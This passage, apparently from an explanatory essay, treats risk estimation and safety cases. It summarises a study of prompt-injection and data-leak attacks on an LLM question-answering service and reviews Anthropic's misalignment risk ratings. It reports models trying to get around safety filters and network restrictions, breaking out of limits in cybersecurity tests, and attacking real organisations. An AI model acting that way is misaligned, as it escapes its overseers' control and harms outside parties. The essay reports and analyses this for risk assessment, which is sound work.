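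So far the number of routes hasn't mattered, because all 40 have the same protection. Then an audit finds that two of them, a forgotten backup server and a supplier's remote login, have only one layer. How much this matters depends on what the attackers know:

| Case | Chance that one campaign succeeds | Chance of a theft in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent layers on every route | 0.1% | 2% |
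| Three layers with a shared cause | 1.07% | 19% |
| The same, but two routes have one layer and attackers choose at random | 1.52% | 26% |
| The same, but attackers always find one of the two weak routes | 10% | 88% |

The team's whole analysis may also be wrong. If the team gives this a 10 percent chance and assumes that theft would then be certain, the 19 percent estimate rises to at most 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1, or 27 percent. The same adjustment would raise the 2 percent estimate to 12 percent.

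### Which changes matter most

A sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which ones matter, gives these yearly chances of a theft after various improvements:

| Improvement | Every route has three layers | Two weak routes, chosen at random | Two weak routes, always found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 26% | 88% |
| Halve every miss rate | 10% | 14% | 64% |
| Remove the shared cause | 2% | 11% | 88% |
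| Cover the weak routes | – | 19% | 19% |
| Remove the shared cause and cover the weak routes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When every route has three layers, halving every miss rate reduces the risk less than removing the shared cause does. It is also probably expensive, because all three layers have to improve. A fourth layer would reduce the 19 percent only to 18 percent if the stolen account could switch that layer off too, but to 2 percent if not.

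If more than about 1 campaign in 10 finds a weak route, the company gains more by covering those routes first; otherwise, it gains more by first removing the shared cause. Attackers who choose at random find a weak route 1 time in 20, but competent attackers look for forgotten servers, so the company should probably cover the weak routes first.

The yearly risk also depends on the number of campaigns. It falls from 19 percent to 10 percent with 10 campaigns a year, and rises to 35 percent with 40. The miss rates are uncertain too. If the team measured each layer's 10 percent in a test of 100 attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. The yearly risk is about 10 percent if all three layers are at the low end of that range, and about 35 percent if all three are at the high end.

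Two less obvious assumptions can change the result even more. The first row of the earlier table assumes that each campaign tries only one route. If every campaign tried all 40, with independent outcomes, there would be 800 attempts a year, and the 2 percent chance of at least one theft would rise to 55 percent. The 19 percent figure also assumes that the shared cause strikes each campaign separately. If it were instead a flaw that had a 1 percent chance of being present all year and let every campaign through, the chance of at least one theft would be only 2.4 percent, but a year with the flaw would have 20 thefts. The average would still be about 0.21 thefts a year.

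If the company tolerates a 1 percent chance of a theft per year, campaigns can succeed at most about 1 time in 2,000. With the shared cause, they succeed about 1 time in 93, and even with three fully independent layers they would succeed twice as often as the limit allows. The company could lower the yearly chance of theft to about 0.25 percent by removing the shared cause, covering the weak routes and halving every miss rate. It would also need to be much more than 90 percent confident in its analysis.

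Under all these assumptions, the company misses its tolerance and needs both repairs, but even both together are not enough. The size of the risk is much less certain, since reasonable people could defend any estimate from 2 to 88 percent.

### A published calculation of what controls are worth

A company also has to decide what each repair is worth. If a theft cost the invented company $5 million and every route had three layers, removing the shared cause would save about $970,000 a year on average. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) made this kind of calculation from real attack results.

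They built a question-answering service around a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The service searched 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers and gave the model whatever matched a question. An automated tool called Garak then attacked it in five ways, first without protection and then with each of three controls:

| | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
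| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks of personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Instructions in the user's prompt | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Prompts written by a second model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total expected loss | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
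| Loss avoided per dollar spent | | – | $9.83 | $5.97 | $0.05 |

The upper rows count successful attacks. The researchers converted these counts to probabilities with Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of success is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This avoids an estimate of zero when every attack fails. They then simulated 10,000 attacks of each type. When an attack succeeded, they drew its cost from a triangular distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For a leak of personal data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on an IBM report about data breaches.

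The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its three values, here $185,000. Multiplying it by the 98 percent chance of success gives about $181,000, almost exactly the simulated result. The simulation therefore adds little to the estimate of expected losses, although it does show how likely very large losses are.

It also adds some noise. The $1,456 that the output filter, NeMo Guardrails, appears to save comes entirely from three types of attack on which it stopped nothing, so the five cents per dollar are random variation. In the test, this configuration of the filter did not work, and Moulton and colleagues suggest that a better one might.

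The high return on access control depends on two questionable assumptions. The researchers modelled the control by making the personal data unavailable, which would stop leaks but would also stop authorised staff from using the data. They also assumed that every control costs $30,000, so the returns rank the controls by their effect and are a poor guide to value for money.

They also compared an annual cost with the loss from one attack of each type, so the return of $9.83 holds if each type happens once a year. If each happened once in ten years, the return would be about $0.98, and access control would not quite pay for itself. This calculation lacks an attack frequency, such as the invented company's figure of 20 campaigns a year.

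The estimated residual loss depends partly on how much testing the researchers did. Access control and redaction each stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data, but Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 52 chance of success, for an expected loss of about $3,600. If 500 attempts had failed, the expected loss would have been about $370. The researchers ran Garak's standard attacks once, on one small model, and never combined two controls. Their figures help identify controls that do almost nothing, but can't be used to estimate how much risk would remain with several controls in place.

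### From an estimate to a safety case

Readers need reasons to believe a figure such as 19 percent. In many industries, a developer has to give those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

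Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the common division into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. After its repairs, the invented company might write:

- **Main claim:** the chance of a theft in the next 12 months is below 1 percent.
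- **Supporting claim:** attackers run at most 20 serious campaigns a year. The evidence is the company's own records and those of similar companies.
- **Supporting claim:** every route has three layers. The evidence is an audit by people who had not seen the team's list of routes.
- **Supporting claim:** at most 1 campaign in 2,000 gets past all three. The evidence is about 6,000 simulated campaigns, none of which succeeded.

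The last item still needs an argument that the simulated campaigns resemble real ones, and a critic would probably attack that argument. People are tempted to leave this step out. Feakins and colleagues found a published safety case template for AI in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

They also complain more broadly that most AI safety cases justify a release by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Under this approach, the invented company would ask during the design why one administrator account can switch off all three layers.

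Keeping a safety case valid is harder for AI. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company using somebody else's model may not control when it changes. They propose linking claims to live measurements. The invented company could check every day that all 40 routes still have three layers, and treat the main claim as unsupported as soon as any route has fewer.

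Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both seem partly right. A team that has to argue for safety has a reason to stop looking for evidence once it has enough to support its case, so an outsider needs to check the result.

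### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed assessments of this kind. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sam Bowman of Anthropic writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and releases each new model with a system card that describes its capabilities and risks.

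These documents state the conclusion in words:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | "very low" |
| 14 August | All models, in the Risk Report | "low" |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

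Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a probability, a range or a period for these words in its summary of the risks. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 percent, a wide range that still excludes the invented company's 19 percent.

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low", as before. From August it rated the risk "low", and readers can't tell whether that meant the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

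The August report, which the blogger thezvi describes in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards don't prevent. It expresses this as the product of the probability of a given kind of misalignment, the harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that remains unmitigated. A moderately likely but limited harm and a very unlikely but enormous one could therefore both be rated "low". Thezvi accepts the definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the total.

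The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had become less certain after models broke out of their intended limits in cybersecurity tests. Similarly, the invented company's estimate rose from 19 to 27 percent because of doubt about the analysis, not because its defences had changed. Raising the rating was sensible, and thezvi agrees with it, but a single word can't show how much of the rating reflects risk and how much reflects doubt.

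Rating a model by comparison with an earlier one also carries over any mistake in the earlier rating. In July, Anthropic argued that Opus 5's risk was very low because Fable 5's was, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long analysis, but small increases in risk can compound. If each of ten successive models were 20 percent riskier than the last, a difference small enough to escape notice, the tenth would be about six times as risky as the starting point.

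The system cards do contain some numbers. Anthropic's monitoring found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Readers can't convert this rate to a count without the total number of monitored outputs.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned one of the verdicts, the February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. After reviewing the report and unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still have been correct for reasons Anthropic had not demonstrated.

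### What a usable report states

A reader who wants to check an estimate, or act on it, needs six things. For the invented company before its repairs, they would look like this:

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Period | The next calendar year, on evidence up to 1 December |
| Attacker | Criminal groups with up to $1 million per campaign; no estimate for states |
| Assumptions | 20 campaigns a year, each along one route; a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause |
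| Range | 26 percent if attackers choose routes at random, up to 88 percent if they know the weak ones, and a separate 10 percent doubt about the analysis |
| Largest contributors | The two weak routes and the administrator account |
| Conditions for revision | Any theft, a new route, more than 30 campaigns in a year, or a change to any layer |

Readers can easily overlook the date a report's evidence ends. Anthropic's pilot report used evidence up to 20 August 2025 but was not final until 26 October. The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July, about a month before publication, and thezvi remarks that a month now seems like a long time.

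The list of threats also belongs with the assumptions, because readers may assume a rating covers more than it does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, goes through the four threat models in Anthropic's report. Cyberattacks have no rating of their own, although incidents in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain. Thezvi adds that the report argues against eight specific pathways to catastrophe, and that ruling these out is weak evidence against pathways nobody has thought of yet.

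Conditions for revision are most useful if the company writes them down in advance, because after a theft managers will be tempted to explain why it was a special case. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in one assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A model maxing out a test would be a good condition to name beforehand, since the estimate then rests on evidence that can no longer change.

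### How an incident should change the estimate

Suppose the invented company is 80 percent sure that its attackers know of no weak route, which gives a yearly risk of 19 percent, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they all know of one, which gives 88 percent. Its overall estimate is 33 percent. After a year with 20 campaigns, it can update these beliefs with Bayes' rule:

| Thefts during the year | Chance that attackers know a weak route | Risk next year if nothing changes |
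| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 22% |
| 1 | 28% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% |

A single theft raises the estimate only a little, because the company already thought one fairly likely. A second would be much stronger evidence that the estimate was too low. But the company shouldn't wait for a second, because investigating the first may show whether it was. If the thieves came in through the forgotten backup server, the risk is 88 percent until the company covers the weak routes and about 19 percent afterwards. A year with no known thefts is reassuring only if the company would have noticed one.

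Near misses provide evidence sooner. If the layers were independent, about one campaign in five years would get past the first two and be stopped by the third. The chance of three such campaigns in one year would be about 1 in 1,000. A company that sees three in a year should conclude that the layers share a weakness or are worse than it thought, even though nobody has stolen anything.

An incident may also reveal that a layer was missing. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, it found that these had not been running on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. It then revised its February assessment of such weapons for the worse. This was right because the February assessment had included a layer that was missing for some users. If the invented company learned that one of three independent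 layers had been off all year, its estimate for that year would rise from 2 to 18 percent, whether or not anyone had broken in.

Some incidents cast doubt on the company's ability to notice incidents. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that they attacked real organisations in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a review it began after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on the expectation that its monitoring would catch seriously misaligned behaviour, and thezvi asks whether it would. An operator in this position should give less weight to earlier periods in which it saw no problems.

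If the thieves used a route that was on nobody's list, the team should raise its doubt about the whole analysis as well as correct one miss rate. Raising that doubt from 10 to 20 percent would increase the invented company's cautious estimate from 27 to 36 percent. Closing the new route would not bring the estimate back to 27, because the team would still have the same reason to suspect that other routes are missing.
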